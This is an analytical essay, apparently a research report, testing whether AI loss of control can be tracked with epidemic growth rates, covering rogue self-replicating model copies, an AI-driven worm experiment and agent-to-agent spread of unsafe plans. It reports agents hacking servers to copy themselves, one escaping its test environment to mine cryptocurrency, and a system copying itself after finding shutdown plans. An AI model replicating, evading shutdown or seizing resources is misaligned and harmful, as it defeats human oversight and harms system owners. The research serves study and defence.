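# Whether AI loss of control has a measurable growth rate, as an epidemic does

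## What a growth variable is and what the delay argument needs

Loss of control over artificial intelligence (AI) is a state in which people can no longer stop, correct or reverse what AI systems do. Developers are expected to watch for it under both California law and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Nobody has a settled way to tell how near it is or how fast it is approaching. Epidemiologists can roughly answer those questions for an infectious disease, even with data that are two weeks old, because infections multiply at a rate they can estimate. Borrowers can answer them exactly for a debt, because the loan contract states the interest rate. Infections and debts are growth variables, which are measurable quantities whose present size drives their further growth. If loss of control had a growth variable too, people could use a known delay in noticing trouble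 to estimate how much worse things already are.

Many people reason about AI as if it had a growth variable, usually by comparing it to COVID-19. In *Something big is happening in AI*, the entrepreneur Matt Shumer (2026) asked his readers to think back to February 2020 and told them they were in the phase when the danger still seems overblown. In *It’s Time to Cry Wolf Over AI*, the columnist Thomas Friedman presented his own fears alongside a remark Donald Trump made about the virus on 10 February 2020, about a month before the lockdowns. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Skynet Isn’t Sci-Fi* attributes the slow response of 2020 partly to uncertainty about the virus and partly to a failure to recognise that the outbreak had already crossed a threshold. Much of this writing shares the idea that by the time trouble is visible, it is far advanced.

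That thought was correct for COVID-19, and anyone with the case counts could quantify it. The AI versions mostly lack such a number or take it from a measure of something else. Shumer's evidence is that AI models now do the technical part of his job, so what grows in his comparison is capability and its effect on work. tportal's *Je li umjetna inteligencija kao covid?* relays a Sky News piece that gives a doubling time of seven months, but for the software work that AI can do. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, warned in September 2026 that a swarm of AI agents could take over the entire internet within six to twelve months. According to The Straits Times' *Are we losing control of AI?*, he made this conditional on capabilities continuing to accelerate without sufficient guardrails, so capability is again what grows. Friedman blames past disasters on a failure of imagination,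 which doesn't depend on a growth rate. A New York Times essay, which Antena 3's *Gândirea apocaliptică* reported in Romanian, criticizes people who draw a rising line and call it the possible fate of humanity.

The critics are right unless a mechanism like contagion or compound interest produces the trend line.

### What the term covers

The one-sentence definition of loss of control leaves out considerable disagreement. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, reviewed 130 works and found no common definition. Even the two most widely backed definitions differ on whether the loss can be reversible. The EU code refers to humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", which could cover a loss that lasts an hour. The 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report, a scientific assessment with government support,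 required "no clear path to regaining control". Stix and colleagues give the example of a coding system that wiped a production database although its instructions forbade any changes. This arguably counts as loss of control under the EU wording, but it does not under the report's, because people easily regained control of the system.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) now uses "loss of control" only for cases in which regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) bases its taxonomy on the difference between those two outcomes. The difference also matters for measurement, because a cost can rise by degrees and someone could in principle track it over time, whereas impossibility is a threshold.

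Stix and colleagues sort cases by severity and by how hard it is to interrupt the harm. "Deviation" covers events that are easy to contain, "Bounded" loss of control covers great damage that people can still contain with difficulty, and "Strict" loss of control is maximal and permanent, as in human extinction. It is simplest to use "loss of control" without a qualifier only for full loss, and to call lesser cases partial or temporary. A loss is partial if people lose control of some systems but keep it over the rest, and temporary if they get it back. The attack of July 2026, in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the AI-hosting company Hugging Face, was both partial and temporary.

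The 2026 International report judged that AI systems showed early signs of the capabilities relevant to full loss of control, but not at the level it would require. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), published in July, agrees, but it cites the same series of reports, so its agreement adds little independent support. It also calls the assessment of loss-of-control risk much more a predictive pursuit than an empirical science.

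Sources also disagree about what counts as loss of control, which affects what to measure. The Singapore document includes both AI systems that actively undermine human control and people who passively cede it. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) goes further and argues that enough disruption could make humans lose control without any AI gaining it. If that is right, a tally of what AI systems have seized (computers, money, copies of themselves) could be zero even as humans lose control. A single variable probably can't cover all of these cases.

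### How fast a thing that spreads will grow

The reproduction number, R, is the average number of new cases that one case causes. The number of cases grows when R is above 1 and shrinks when it is below 1. The growth rate, r, is the proportional increase in cases per unit of time, which R does not measure. The doubling time is ln 2 / r, or roughly 0.69 / r. Calculating r from R requires the generation time, Tg, the average time from one case to the cases it causes.

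Suppose that every case infects others exactly Tg days after its own infection. The number of new cases then multiplies by R once every Tg days. Exponential growth at rate r multiplies it by exp(r × Tg) over the same stretch, so

R = exp(r × Tg).

With R = 2, cases double once per generation. If Tg is 5 days, they double every 5 days, and after 20 days there are sixteen new cases for each one at the start. If Tg is 20 days, there are only two. R alone therefore does not determine how fast cases grow, as Parag, Thompson and Donnelly (2022) point out in *Are epidemic growth rates more informative than reproduction numbers?* R and r are equivalent only as measures of whether cases are rising or falling, since R = 1 corresponds to r = 0.

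Actual generation times vary from case to case. Wallinga and Lipsitch (2006), in *How generation intervals shape the relationship between growth rates and reproductive numbers*, worked out the general relation from an equation that demographers use for births. Let g(a) be the share of its onward infections that a typical case causes at a time a after its own infection. Today's new cases come from people who caught the disease a days ago, for every possible a. Under steady exponential growth, the number who caught it on that earlier day was exp(−r × a) times today's number. Add up the contributions, divide both sides by today's number, and the result is

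1 = R × ∫ exp(−r × a) g(a) da, or R = 1 / M(−r),

where M is the moment generating function of the generation times: M(z) is the average of exp(z × a) over all of them. If all generation times equal Tg, this collapses into the simple formula above. Wallinga and Lipsitch prove that the simple formula gives the highest R compatible with a given growth rate and mean generation time. The reason is intuitive enough. When generation times are spread out, the early infections start to compound sooner, and they more than make up for the late ones, so a smaller R produces the same growth.

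How much this matters depends on the disease. For the 1918 influenza, with a median growth rate of 0.20 per day across 45 American cities and a mean generation time of 2.85 days, Wallinga and Lipsitch get an R of 1.77 from the simple formula, 1.57 from the standard textbook model, and 1.73 from generation times observed in Japanese households. The estimates differ much more for hepatitis C, with growth of 0.096 per year and a generation time of about 20 years, where the simple formula gives 6.8 and the textbook model gives 2.9. In a population of several groups that mix unevenly, R is calculated from a table of who infects whom (the next-generation matrix), and *The time-dependent reproduction number for epidemics in heterogeneous populations* shows that the link between R and r then also depends on contact patterns.

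So in a new epidemic, people fit a growth rate to case counts, then infer R from it using an assumption about generation times. When Parag and colleagues gave their estimator a mean generation time that was a third too short in a simulated epidemic, its estimates of R shifted noticeably, while the growth rate changed little. Pellis, Scarabel and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in control of COVID-19*, found that a single growth rate of 0.25 per day was compatible with values of R from 2 to 5, depending mainly on how much people transmit before they have symptoms.

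Knowing "the R of AI" would help us work out how much transmission we must prevent to halt the spread, but not how far the spread would go during a delay. For that we need the growth rate, r, which we can't calculate from R without a generation time.

### A debt, where the rate is known

Debt is a clearer example. If a lender charges interest at a rate i and the borrower repays a fraction p of the balance each year, the balance grows at the rate i − p. At 7% a year with no repayment, a debt of 10,000 dollars grows to about 19,700 dollars in ten years. If the rate is fixed, the borrower can calculate what she owes from the original contract, without any recent data.

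Many borrowers pay a fixed sum instead, and this creates a tipping point. At 7% interest, paying $700 a year keeps a balance of $10,000 constant. A larger balance grows despite the payments, and a smaller one shrinks.

Epidemiologists have to estimate an epidemic's growth rate under pressure and from poor data, and their early estimates can be badly off. The first published doubling times for COVID-19, mostly from China, were around 6 to 7 days. Pellis and colleagues later put the average for unconstrained spread in Europe at just under 3 days, with countries ranging from 2.2 to 4.3 days.

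### The delay argument

The detection lag is the time between an event and its discovery by the people responsible. Call it L, and let N(t) be the true number of cases at time t. People who look at their data at time t are really looking at N(t − L). If N grows exponentially at the rate r, then

N(t) / N(t − L) = exp(r × L) = 2^(L / doubling time).

The delay argument is only that the true level exceeds the observed level by a factor of 2 to the power of the lag divided by the doubling time. If cases double every 3 days and the lag is 14 days, they double about 4.67 times during the lag, so the true number is about 25 times the observed number. If a health ministry knew of 1,000 cases, there would be about 25,000.

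Both numbers are plausible. Three days is the European average just mentioned, and *Effective pandemic policy design through feedback does not need accurate predictions* uses a 14-day delay for case counts from hospital testing. For rapid public testing it uses a 2-day delay, which reduces the hidden factor from 25 to 1.6. In its simulations, the shorter delay cut cumulative cases by 80%, because a policy that reacts to fresh data can be firmer and earlier.

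The argument also worked well in practice. Pellis and colleagues estimated that the typical delay from infection to detection was at least 9 days almost everywhere they looked. That was long enough for three doublings, so they expected cases to rise about eightfold before any measure showed an effect. The British government told people with symptoms to isolate from 13 March 2020. Daily confirmed cases kept growing at the old rate for about 9 days and rose roughly eightfold before growth began to slow.

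Still, the factor of 25 is sensitive to the doubling time, which is in the exponent. With the same 14-day lag, the factor is about 10 at a doubling time of 4.3 days and about 80 at 2.2 days, the range that Pellis and colleagues found between countries. An analyst who trusted the early figure of 7 days would have multiplied by 4 instead of 25, giving an estimate too low by a factor of six.

The simple formula for the hidden factor assumes that every case takes equally long to surface. If some surface at once and others after months, the factor is smaller, because today's reports then include many of today's cases. The simple formula for R is an upper limit for the same mathematical reason. An average lag on its own therefore gives only an upper limit on the hidden factor. For example, if each undetected case has the same chance of coming to light on any given day, and the mean lag is still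 14 days, the factor falls from 25 to about 4.

Undercounting is a separate and less serious problem. If testing consistently finds one infection in ten, the observed growth rate is still right, as Pellis and colleagues note, and multiplying the count by ten gives the total number of infections. The observed growth rate becomes misleading when that share changes. If twice as many people look for infections, reports can double while the number of infections stays the same.

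### Growth of other kinds

Everything above rests on exponential growth. Without it the factor of 25 has no basis, though a delay may still hide something.

If growth is linear, with 100 new cases every day, a 14-day lag always hides 1,400 cases. The true total is twice the known total when 1,400 cases are known, but only 10% higher when 14,000 are known. The hidden cases shrink relative to the known ones, so waiting makes the known total proportionally more accurate.

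Growth that runs into a ceiling causes the opposite error, because it looks exponential at first. In a town of 100,000 where 20,000 people are known to have caught a disease, with the same 14-day lag and an initial doubling time of 3 days, the delay argument would give half a million cases. On the usual S-shaped curve, where growth slows in proportion to the people still left to infect, the true number would be about 86,000, roughly 4 times the known count. Growth also slows long before any natural ceiling when people react. Confirmed cases in Italy were doubling about every 3 days in late February 2020, but by the beginning of March, after local lockdowns and university closures, the doubling time was about 4 days.

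A quantity that stays at zero and then jumps to its full value has no growth rate before the jump, and multiplying zero by 25 still gives zero. The relevant measure in this case is a hazard rate, the chance per unit of time that the event happens given that it has not happened yet, which cannot be obtained from a trend in past cases.

A quantity can also rise steeply without driving its own growth. If more people drink from a contaminated well each week, cases rise, perhaps exponentially for a while, even though no patient infects another. The growth comes from the increasing number of people using the well, and it ends when the well is closed. Extrapolating the case curve would work until that day and then fail completely, and the failure could not be predicted from the curve.

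### Five tests

These failures suggest what to ask of any candidate for a growth variable of AI loss of control.

1. Can it be counted? There have to be units, and a way of finding them that catches a roughly constant share, or the trend in reports need not be the trend in fact.
2. Does it drive its own growth? More of it today has to cause more of it tomorrow.
3. Is its growth rate steady over the lag? The delay argument carries an old rate across the period that nobody can see yet, so the rate has to hold for that long, though no longer.
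4. Is there a known threshold? This can be a point at which growth sustains itself, as at R = 1 (in AI research the corresponding point depends on the loop gain, which is how strongly an improvement in AI feeds back into further improvement), or a level beyond which recovery fails.
5. Does its level track loss of control? A variable can pass the other four tests and measure something else.

An epidemic in its first weeks passes nearly all of these tests, if we change the fifth to be about serious illness. People can count cases, though imperfectly, and existing cases cause new ones. In Britain, the growth rate held for the 9 days that mattered, although it would not have held for 90. R = 1 is one threshold and the number of hospital beds is another. In Italy, hospital and intensive-care numbers grew at rates similar to those of confirmed cases, so the case count tracked the harm people feared.

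A debt does even better on the first four, and somewhat worse on the fifth. The balance is known to the cent, interest accrues on unpaid interest, the contract fixes the rate, and the borrower can calculate the balance at which her payments no longer cover the interest. But depending on income, a balance that ruins one household may hardly affect another.

Most existing work on AI loss of control offers rankings rather than counts. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* defines warning levels from 0 (normal operation) to 5 (control mechanisms have failed), with isolated incidents in deployed systems at level 2 and widespread ones at level 4. Such a scale can help officials decide when to act, but it can't give a doubling time, because level 4 is not twice level 2. The institute also expects loss of control to emerge gradually rather than all at once. If so,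 there might be something to measure along the way, though gradual change can just as well be linear rather than exponential.

Stix and colleagues come closer to giving a number by placing twelve scenarios on a logarithmic scale of economic damage, from about $30 billion to $550 trillion. But these figures are estimates of the damage imagined outcomes would do, so nobody can measure their growth from month to month.

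Thresholds are also unsettled. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a study for the research organisation RAND, found no clear point at which an incident should trigger an emergency response. It also found no consensus on which AI capabilities could lead to loss of control or on what the best warning signs are. This lack of consensus matters most for the fifth test. Epidemiologists knew in March 2020 that infections led to full hospitals, and roughly how many infections it took. For AI, each candidate variable needs its own argument that more of it means less control.

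## AI copies that replicate and pay for themselves

Rogue copies of AI models are the closest thing in AI to infections. A rogue copy is a running instance of a model that no authorised person controls. If rogue copies can start others, people can count them as cases, each of which causes new ones. Instructions can also spread from agent to agent, but that is a different process because the models stay where they are. Unlike a virus, a copy of a large model needs an expensive computer, which it has to rent or take over. Growth in the number of copies therefore depends on how much they can earn and how many poorly protected machines they can reach.

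In November 2024 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, called this danger the "rogue replication threat model". *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research group Palisade, summarises the threat model as autonomous agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown. METR was describing a possibility, because the leading models at the time could not yet complete every step.

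*RepliBench*, a set of tests from the British government's AI Security Institute, splits self-replication into four abilities. An agent would have to obtain its own weights (the learned numbers that make up a model), get money or computing power, install itself on new machines, and keep its access to them while evading human control. In Gulf News' *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios*, Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, described one way this could happen. In his scenario, an agent arranges to run on a cloud company's hardware, where its developer can't switch it off, and then spreads by hacking more hardware or finding money to pay for it. The hardware's owners may not know the agent is there.

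AI companies' policies now treat replication as less of a concern, even though models have become better at it. According to Air and colleagues, Anthropic's safety policy at first treated autonomous replication as a trigger for stricter safeguards. The 2024 version demoted it to a "checkpoint", and the 2026 version dropped it from the relevant thresholds. OpenAI moved it to a research category, so it no longer holds up releases. In October 2026, two Anthropic researchers, Zhou and Freeman, warned in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* that small models may be months away from being able to replicate across cheap household devices.

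No population of AI copies that replicate and pay for themselves is publicly known to exist. *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, 2026) lists breaking into and out of computer systems among the things AI agents have already done, and lists full escape as still hypothetical.

### The balance between copying and shutdown

Suppose that each rogue copy starts b new copies per day on average, and that people find and shut down a fraction d of all copies per day. The population then grows at the rate

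r = b − d.

An average copy survives for 1/d days and starts b new copies per day, so R = b / d. The population grows when b is larger than d, or equivalently when R is above 1.

Copies can pay for growth in two ways. They can seize machines, or they can earn money, in which case each copy has to cover its own running cost before anything is left for new ones. So

b = copies started on seized machines + (income − running cost) / cost of starting a copy,

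where everything except the last item is per copy per day.

In an example with invented numbers, a copy seizes nothing, earns $50 a day and pays $40 a day for its computer, and starting another copy costs $200. The surplus of $10 a day pays for a new copy every 20 days, so b is 0.05. If people shut down 4% of copies a day, the average copy lasts 25 days, R is 1.25, and the population grows by 1% a day. A thousand copies become about 2,700 after 100 days. If people shut down 6% a day instead, R is 0.83 and the thousand copies shrink to about 370 over the same period.

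The running cost in this example is realistic. Air and colleagues estimate that a chip able to run the smaller of their models rents for $1 to $2 an hour, or $24 to $48 a day.

Growth depends heavily on income when copies earn only slightly more than they cost. If income in the example rises by a fifth, to $60 a day, the surplus doubles and so does b. If people shut down 4% of copies a day, the growth rate then rises from 1% to 6% a day, and the doubling time falls from 69 days to 12. If income instead drops by a fifth, to $40, no copy can pay for another, and the population shrinks as people shut copies down. A small improvement in what AI agents can earn could therefore turn a harmless population into a fast-growing one without much warning.

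The number of copies grows like a debt, at the interest rate minus the repayment rate, which is 5% a day minus 4% in the first case above. Unlike the interest rate on a fixed-rate loan, b can fall as the copies multiply. Copies that compete for the same work or the same victims will drive down each other's income, and they will run out of machines that are easy to seize.

The shutdown rate won't stay fixed either, because investigators have limited staff. If they can shut down at most 40 copies a day, they are like a borrower who repays a fixed sum each day, however large the debt. With b at 0.05, 800 copies start 40 new ones a day, so 800 is the tipping point above which the population grows despite the shutdowns. If investigators discover 200 copies immediately, they can eliminate all of them within six days. If they take 30 days to notice, the 200 have become about 900, which start 45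 a day, and the population keeps growing unless investigators find a faster method.

Cloud companies might well find a weakness in self-replicating AI copies. Copies of the same model are likely to share weaknesses, so a single discovery could let a company remove thousands at once.

### How far copying has gone in experiments

Nobody has measured b or d for copies in the wild, but researchers have measured parts of these rates in laboratories, under conditions that mostly favoured the copies.

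The early experiments tested whether a system could install itself on a machine it could already use. *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (2024), from Fudan University in Shanghai, reported that two systems could do so. Both were built on openly available models of about 70 billion parameters, which are the numbers in a model's weights and the usual measure of its size. A follow-up, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025), tested 32 systems ten times each. Eleven produced a separate, working copy. The success rate rose with size, from 10% at 14 billion parameters to 70% at 123 billion.

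The Fudan researchers supplied the agent software, an instruction to replicate and access to the target device. Their results cover the installation step in b, but not how a copy would find its next machine, pay for it or keep it.

Air and colleagues also required agents to break into the server where they would install the copy. They gave the agents an instruction, the server's address and ordinary software tools. The researchers had built the server with one easy weakness, no defences and enough computing power to run the model. Qwen3.6-27B, an open model with 27 billion parameters, produced a working copy of itself in 16 of 48 runs, or 33%. The larger Qwen3.5-122B succeeded in 19% of runs. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81%, up from 6% for Opus 4 nine months earlier. But Opus had no access to its own weights and installed a copy of the Qwen model instead, so any further copying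 would depend on Qwen's success rate, not Opus's.

These percentages also leave out the runs in which a model refused the task, and Qwen3.5-122B refused 77 times out of 124. Refusals can do little to slow growth, though, because anyone who runs an open model can train it not to refuse.

Air and colleagues then let the copies continue by themselves. Starting from one instruction, Qwen3.6-27B spread through a chain of servers on three continents, making three successive copies in 2 hours and 41 minutes, or about 54 minutes per generation. If every copy kept making new ones at that rate and nobody shut any down, the population would double every 54 minutes. The paper cites a median of ten days for companies to detect an intrusion. Over that delay, the population would double 268 times, producing about as many copies as there are atoms in the observable universe.

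The arithmetic is right, but the growth rate could not last anywhere near ten days. At that rate, there would be more than 100 million copies after the first day, and suitable machines would run out before then. In the experiment, each copy made only one other, so the number of copies grew linearly.

We can't get R from this experiment either. In a separate series of tests, Qwen3.5-122B's success rate fell from 19% on the first target to 9% on the second and 6% on the third, though the targets differed. At 6%, a copy would have to attack about 17 such machines before it was shut down for R to reach 1. A copy that made one attempt an hour for ten days would start about 14 others if every attempt was on a suitable machine, but 0.014 if only one in a thousand was. Air and colleagues think finding such machines is probably the main bottleneck, but they did not test that step.

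### The one population that grew

Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, came closer to observing an epidemic. A worm is malware that copies itself from machine to machine, and theirs used an open AI model to work out how to attack each one. They released it 15 times into an isolated network of 33 virtual machines and let it run for seven days each time without intervening. It spread to 20.4 machines on average and reached up to seven generations.

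The number of infected machines grew linearly at first, then more slowly as fewer uninfected machines remained and those left were harder to infect. This is the most relevant result so far for the delay argument, and it counts against that argument, which depends on exponential growth. Growth was plausibly linear because the copies shared computing power and divided a short list of targets, so doubling the number of copies did not double the number of successful attacks. A much larger network might have allowed a longer period of exponential growth.

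Other conditions favoured the worm. Guan and colleagues gave it specialised tools and built at least one weakness into every machine. They installed no defensive software, and nobody tried to remove the worm, so the experiment measured b with d close to zero. They also ran the AI model on a shared pool of chips outside the simulated network, which may have sped up the spread. In a separate test with real chips attached, the worm set up its own model on a new machine in 69% of 32 attempts.

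Estimating R would require looking only at the early copies, before targets ran short. Dividing all new infections by the number of copies that could have caused them doesn't work, because every copy except the first has exactly one parent. With 20.4 new copies among 21.4 in total, the average is 0.95 however fast the worm spread at the start.

### Money, and staying online

Of the tests here, only AISI's cover earning and persistence as well as copying. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives results for 11 of the 20 RepliBench evaluations. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. They did best at obtaining money and computing power, and worst at installing themselves on new machines and keeping access to them.

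That twelvefold rise is in how often models pass a test, which can't go above 100% and doesn't measure how many copies exist. A model would also have to complete all four stages in sequence. If it had a 60% chance at each stage, and the chances were independent, it would complete all four only 13% of the time. AISI says that even success on every component would not guarantee replication in the real world.

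A copy can pay for itself only if it earns at least as much as its computer costs to rent. At the rents Air and colleagues quote, a copy of one of the smaller models must earn about $720 to $1,440 a month to break even. A copy of Qwen3.5-122B, which needs two chips of a more powerful type, would have to earn about $3,600 to $5,760 a month.

The RepliBench tests of spring 2025 suggest that banks were a serious obstacle. Models sometimes persuaded simulated people to give them money, and they handled cryptocurrency well, but all of them failed a simulated identity check. AISI concluded that they would struggle to use the ordinary financial system without human helpers, although it expected better image generators to make the check easier to pass.

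An agent on a seized machine can support itself much more easily, because somebody else pays for the electricity and hardware and any income is surplus. Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* mentions an experimental agent that, according to researchers linked to Alibaba, escaped its test environment and mined cryptocurrency without permission. That is a real case of an AI system turning computing power into money, but it doesn't show the money buying more computing power for more copies.

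People are also giving agents more access to money. AISI examined over 1,000 publicly listed tools that connect AI agents to financial services. Between December 2024 and July 2025, a growing share of the new tools let agents carry out transactions rather than only read data. But an agent that can move a client's money doesn't own it, and the client can usually withdraw the permission. Calculating the balance requires knowing how much money and computing power agents can spend without anyone's approval, and a count of tools is a poor substitute for that figure.

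### A forecast to compare with events

*AI 2027 - Rogue Replication Timeline* (Ånestrand, 2025), a fictional scenario written in May 2025, is unusual in giving figures for a whole population of rogue AI copies. The copies appear in mid-2026, after a developer releases a capable open model. They number about 100,000 by November 2026, about a million in early 2027 and 1.7 million by mid-2027. In November 2026, 70% of them mainly aim to earn money, and they spend most of their earnings on more computing power.

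Starting from one copy, the population would have to double every eight or nine days to reach 100,000 by November. Since people launch many of the copies in the scenario, the true doubling time would be longer. The next tenfold increase takes several months. So even here the early growth rate does not last, and extrapolating it from the first autumn would badly overestimate the following summer's population.

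The scenario's timeline already looks too early. It has governments assembling teams to hunt rogue copies by October 2026, while Sourbut still regarded full escape as hypothetical. A hidden population is possible, but one of the size the scenario describes would be hard to miss because it would use so much computing power.

Most of the copies in Ånestrand's scenario begin with a person who launches them on purpose, and this seems the likelier route in reality too. AISI found no evidence of models trying to replicate spontaneously. Pan and colleagues reported cases in which a system copied itself without explicit instruction after finding plans to shut it down, but they had set up the situation to test for this. Who starts the first copy makes little difference to the growth rate, since a criminal who releases a replicating agent and can't recall it creates the same problem as an agent that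 replicates spontaneously.

### Are the models too big to spread?

The main objection is that large AI models are too big to spread unnoticed. Jeff Watkins of the consultancy NorthStar Intelligence told Live Science that replicating a full language model is nothing like copying a small computer worm, and that the most powerful models need too many resources to replicate at all. The Qwen model in the Palisade study takes up about 119 gigabytes. Moving that much data around a monitored company network is likely to attract attention, and few servers on the internet have the chips to run the model.

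This objection is strong for the best models but weaker for small open ones. Some of the systems that copied themselves in the Fudan study had only 14 billion parameters and could run on a personal computer. Small models are also improving quickly. In the Palisade tests, Qwen3.5-35B never produced a working copy in 25 runs, while its successor of the same size did so in 4 of 31. With so few runs, chance may explain part of the difference, but the smaller Qwen3.6-27B did better than both.

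Zhou and Freeman went furthest in testing the objection, using very cheap hardware. A 9-billion-parameter model set up a working AI model on eight of nine types of device. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers*, the researchers also ran a 26-billion-parameter model across 15 television boxes that cost about $55 each. Together the boxes produced 0.39 tokens (word fragments) per second. If making a new copy took 100,000 tokens of reasoning (an invented figure), the boxes would need about three days to make one, and the copy would need another 15 boxes to run on. This fits Zhou and Freeman's suggestion that such a replicator would have a doubling time of days.

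However, they did not show a small model replicating itself across such devices. The model that completed their simplified replication test, GLM-5.2, has 744 billion parameters and takes up more than a terabyte. It reached all eight machines in four out of five trials, but it ran on a separate server throughout and installed a much smaller model on each machine. Tom's Hardware points out that no model small enough to fit on the target devices can finish the job. The smaller models could not have carried on without the server, so switching it off would have ended the spread.

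This result is compatible with Palisade's, in which a model of 27 billion parameters did copy itself from start to finish. The tasks were different, and Palisade's model copied itself to servers with powerful chips. Success rates in this field depend on the model, its tools and its target, so they don't carry over from one experiment to another.

Zhou and Freeman expect small models to match GLM-5.2 on their test by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at the historical rate. In Geo News' *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026), Ciaran Martin, the former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, called their work interesting but saw "more than a hint of vendor exaggeration". Jessica Ji of Georgetown University said the possibility is worth considering, but that nobody yet knows how likely it is.

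The size objection seems right for now. It is less reassuring about 2027, because it depends on small models falling short of what replication requires, and that shortfall is shrinking.

### What a count of copies would tell us

If rogue copies did start to spread, counting them would be harder than counting infections because it isn't always clear what one copy is. The model on the television boxes was a single copy spread over 15 devices. In the worm experiment, only 5 of the 33 machines were meant to have chips that could run the AI model, and the worm on the other 28 relied on a model running elsewhere. Counting infected machines would give a much higher number than counting running models. Either count could still give the right growth rate if investigators kept to one definition and found a constant share of the cases.

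The delay argument would then apply for a while. If detection lagged by ten days, the true population would be 32 times the observed one at a doubling time of two days, and 4 times at five days. The lag might be longer for household devices, since hardly anyone monitors a television box for intruders. The estimate could be useful for a few doublings, but it would become less reliable as shortages of machines and income slowed growth, as they did in both the worm experiment and Ånestrand's scenario.

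A large population of copies would not necessarily mean a serious loss of control. AISI says replication could cause anything from a minor annoyance, like a malignant spam bot, to costly cyberattacks. A hundred thousand copies of a weak model might do less harm than ten copies of a much stronger one, so the count would need to be weighted by what the copies can do, but there is no agreed way to do that.

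R may be more informative than the number of copies. If R stays above 1 while governments and cloud companies are doing their best to shut copies down, their current methods can't stop the spread, which is already a partial loss of control. The loss becomes full only if stronger methods also fail or cost too much. In Ånestrand's scenario, governments could eliminate the copies by shutting down most of the world's data centres, but decide they can't afford to.

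## Unsafe behaviour that spreads from agent to agent

Rogue copies need machines to run on, and suitable machines are scarce. An unsafe plan can spread more easily because it passes between agents that are already running on somebody else's computers. One agent writes the plan into a message or a shared file, and another reads it and acts on it. Neither model's weights change. The plan exists only as text, in an agent's context (everything the model can read while it works on a task) or in a memory file that the agent rereads in later tasks.

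Epidemic models suit this process well, and researchers have developed them further here than for rogue copies. They have a formula for R, and one group has measured R in simulated populations of agents. R was above 1, but the number of infected agents did not grow exponentially.

### A formula for R

In September 2026, Wu, Ying and colleagues at Tencent's Zhuque Lab proposed an epidemic model in *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, partly in response to the attack on Hugging Face two months earlier. The cases in their model are sessions, each of which is one agent working in one context. A session can start behaving unsafely on its own or adopt an unsafe plan from another session. It can recover when the agent corrects itself or when somebody resets or isolates the session.

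Spontaneous deviations can be very rare per decision and still happen often in a large system. If one decision in 10,000 is a deviation and a company's agents make 10,000 decisions a day, the chance of at least one deviation that day is 63%. This assumes that deviations are independent, but agents that share a model and instructions may well deviate at the same time. Making spontaneous deviations rarer reduces the number of outbreaks that start, but it does not limit how far an outbreak spreads once it has started.

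That depends on the basic reproduction number, R0, which is the value of R at the beginning, when no other session has yet adopted the plan. Fan-out is the average number of sessions to which an affected session passes the plan before it recovers, and q is the probability that a session adopts a plan it receives. If all sessions are alike,

R0 = fan-out × q.

If q is 0.4, an affected session has to reach more than 2.5 others on average for the plan to keep spreading. If q is 0.95, the threshold is only about 1.05, so the plan could keep spreading among agents that hand their work to slightly more than one successor on average.

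Below the threshold every outbreak dies out, though it may affect several sessions first. One seed causes an average of R0 further cases, which cause R0² more, and so on, for an average total of 1 / (1 − R0) affected sessions, including the seed. That total is 5 at R0 = 0.8, 10 at 0.9 and 100 at 0.99. Close to the threshold, therefore, a slightly more persuasive plan or a slightly slower reset greatly increases the average size of an outbreak.

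Real systems mix different models, and some adopt unsafe plans more readily than others. Wu and colleagues account for this with the next-generation matrix. Each entry is the average number of sessions of one type that an infected session of the same or another type will infect. R0 is the spectral radius of the matrix, the factor by which the number of infected sessions is multiplied each generation once the mix of types has settled.

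Suppose a system contains equal numbers of careless and careful agents. On average, a careless one infects 1.5 careless agents and 0.1 careful ones, while a careful one infects 0.1 careless agents and 0.3 careful ones. The outbreak's long-run growth factor per generation is 1.51, the spectral radius of the matrix of these four numbers. This is higher than the simple average of 1.0 (careless agents infect 1.6 others and careful agents 0.4) because after a few generations about 92% of the affected agents are careless. A group of careless agents that mostly talk to each other can therefore keep an outbreak going even if the typical agent in the system resists it.

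For any R, the growth rate also depends on timing. With an R0 of 2 and a constant recovery rate, the number of affected sessions doubles every 42 minutes if sessions stay affected for an hour on average, and every 17 hours if they stay affected for a day.

### How readily agents adopt an unsafe plan

Wu and colleagues then tested adoption on 20 simulated administrative and technical tasks. They compared how often an agent took a forbidden action when given an ordinary task, when asked directly to take that action, and when taking over unfinished work already heading towards it.

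In the main test, four models caused harm in 0–5% of ordinary tasks and in 40–95% of tasks they took over from another agent. Direct requests led to harm in 10–90% of cases, and for every model this rate was lower than for inherited tasks. DeepSeek's model caused harm in 5% of ordinary tasks, 40% of direct requests and 85% of inherited tasks. An agent that almost never starts something harmful, and often refuses when asked, may still finish what another agent has begun, which safety tests that examine one agent at a time would miss.

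Wu and colleagues warn against reading the 40–95% as q and using it to calculate the fan-out that an outbreak would need, as in the example above. Their test counted harmful actions that an agent carried out, whereas q also covers an agent that passes the plan on without acting on it. They also wrote the unsafe histories with a modified model, and ordinary messages between agents may be less persuasive. They state that measuring contact rates, recovery rates and R0 still requires experiments on whole groups of agents. The 0–5% also does not establish how often deviations arise naturally, because each model attempted each task only once, and no harm in 20 attempts is compatible with a true rate as high as 13.9%.

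A study of 14 public set-ups for testing agents found that agents can have more contact than their operators intend. Under one program's default settings, two supposedly separate environments could exchange information. This shows a possible route for contagion, but not how often agents would find or use it.

### An R that somebody measured

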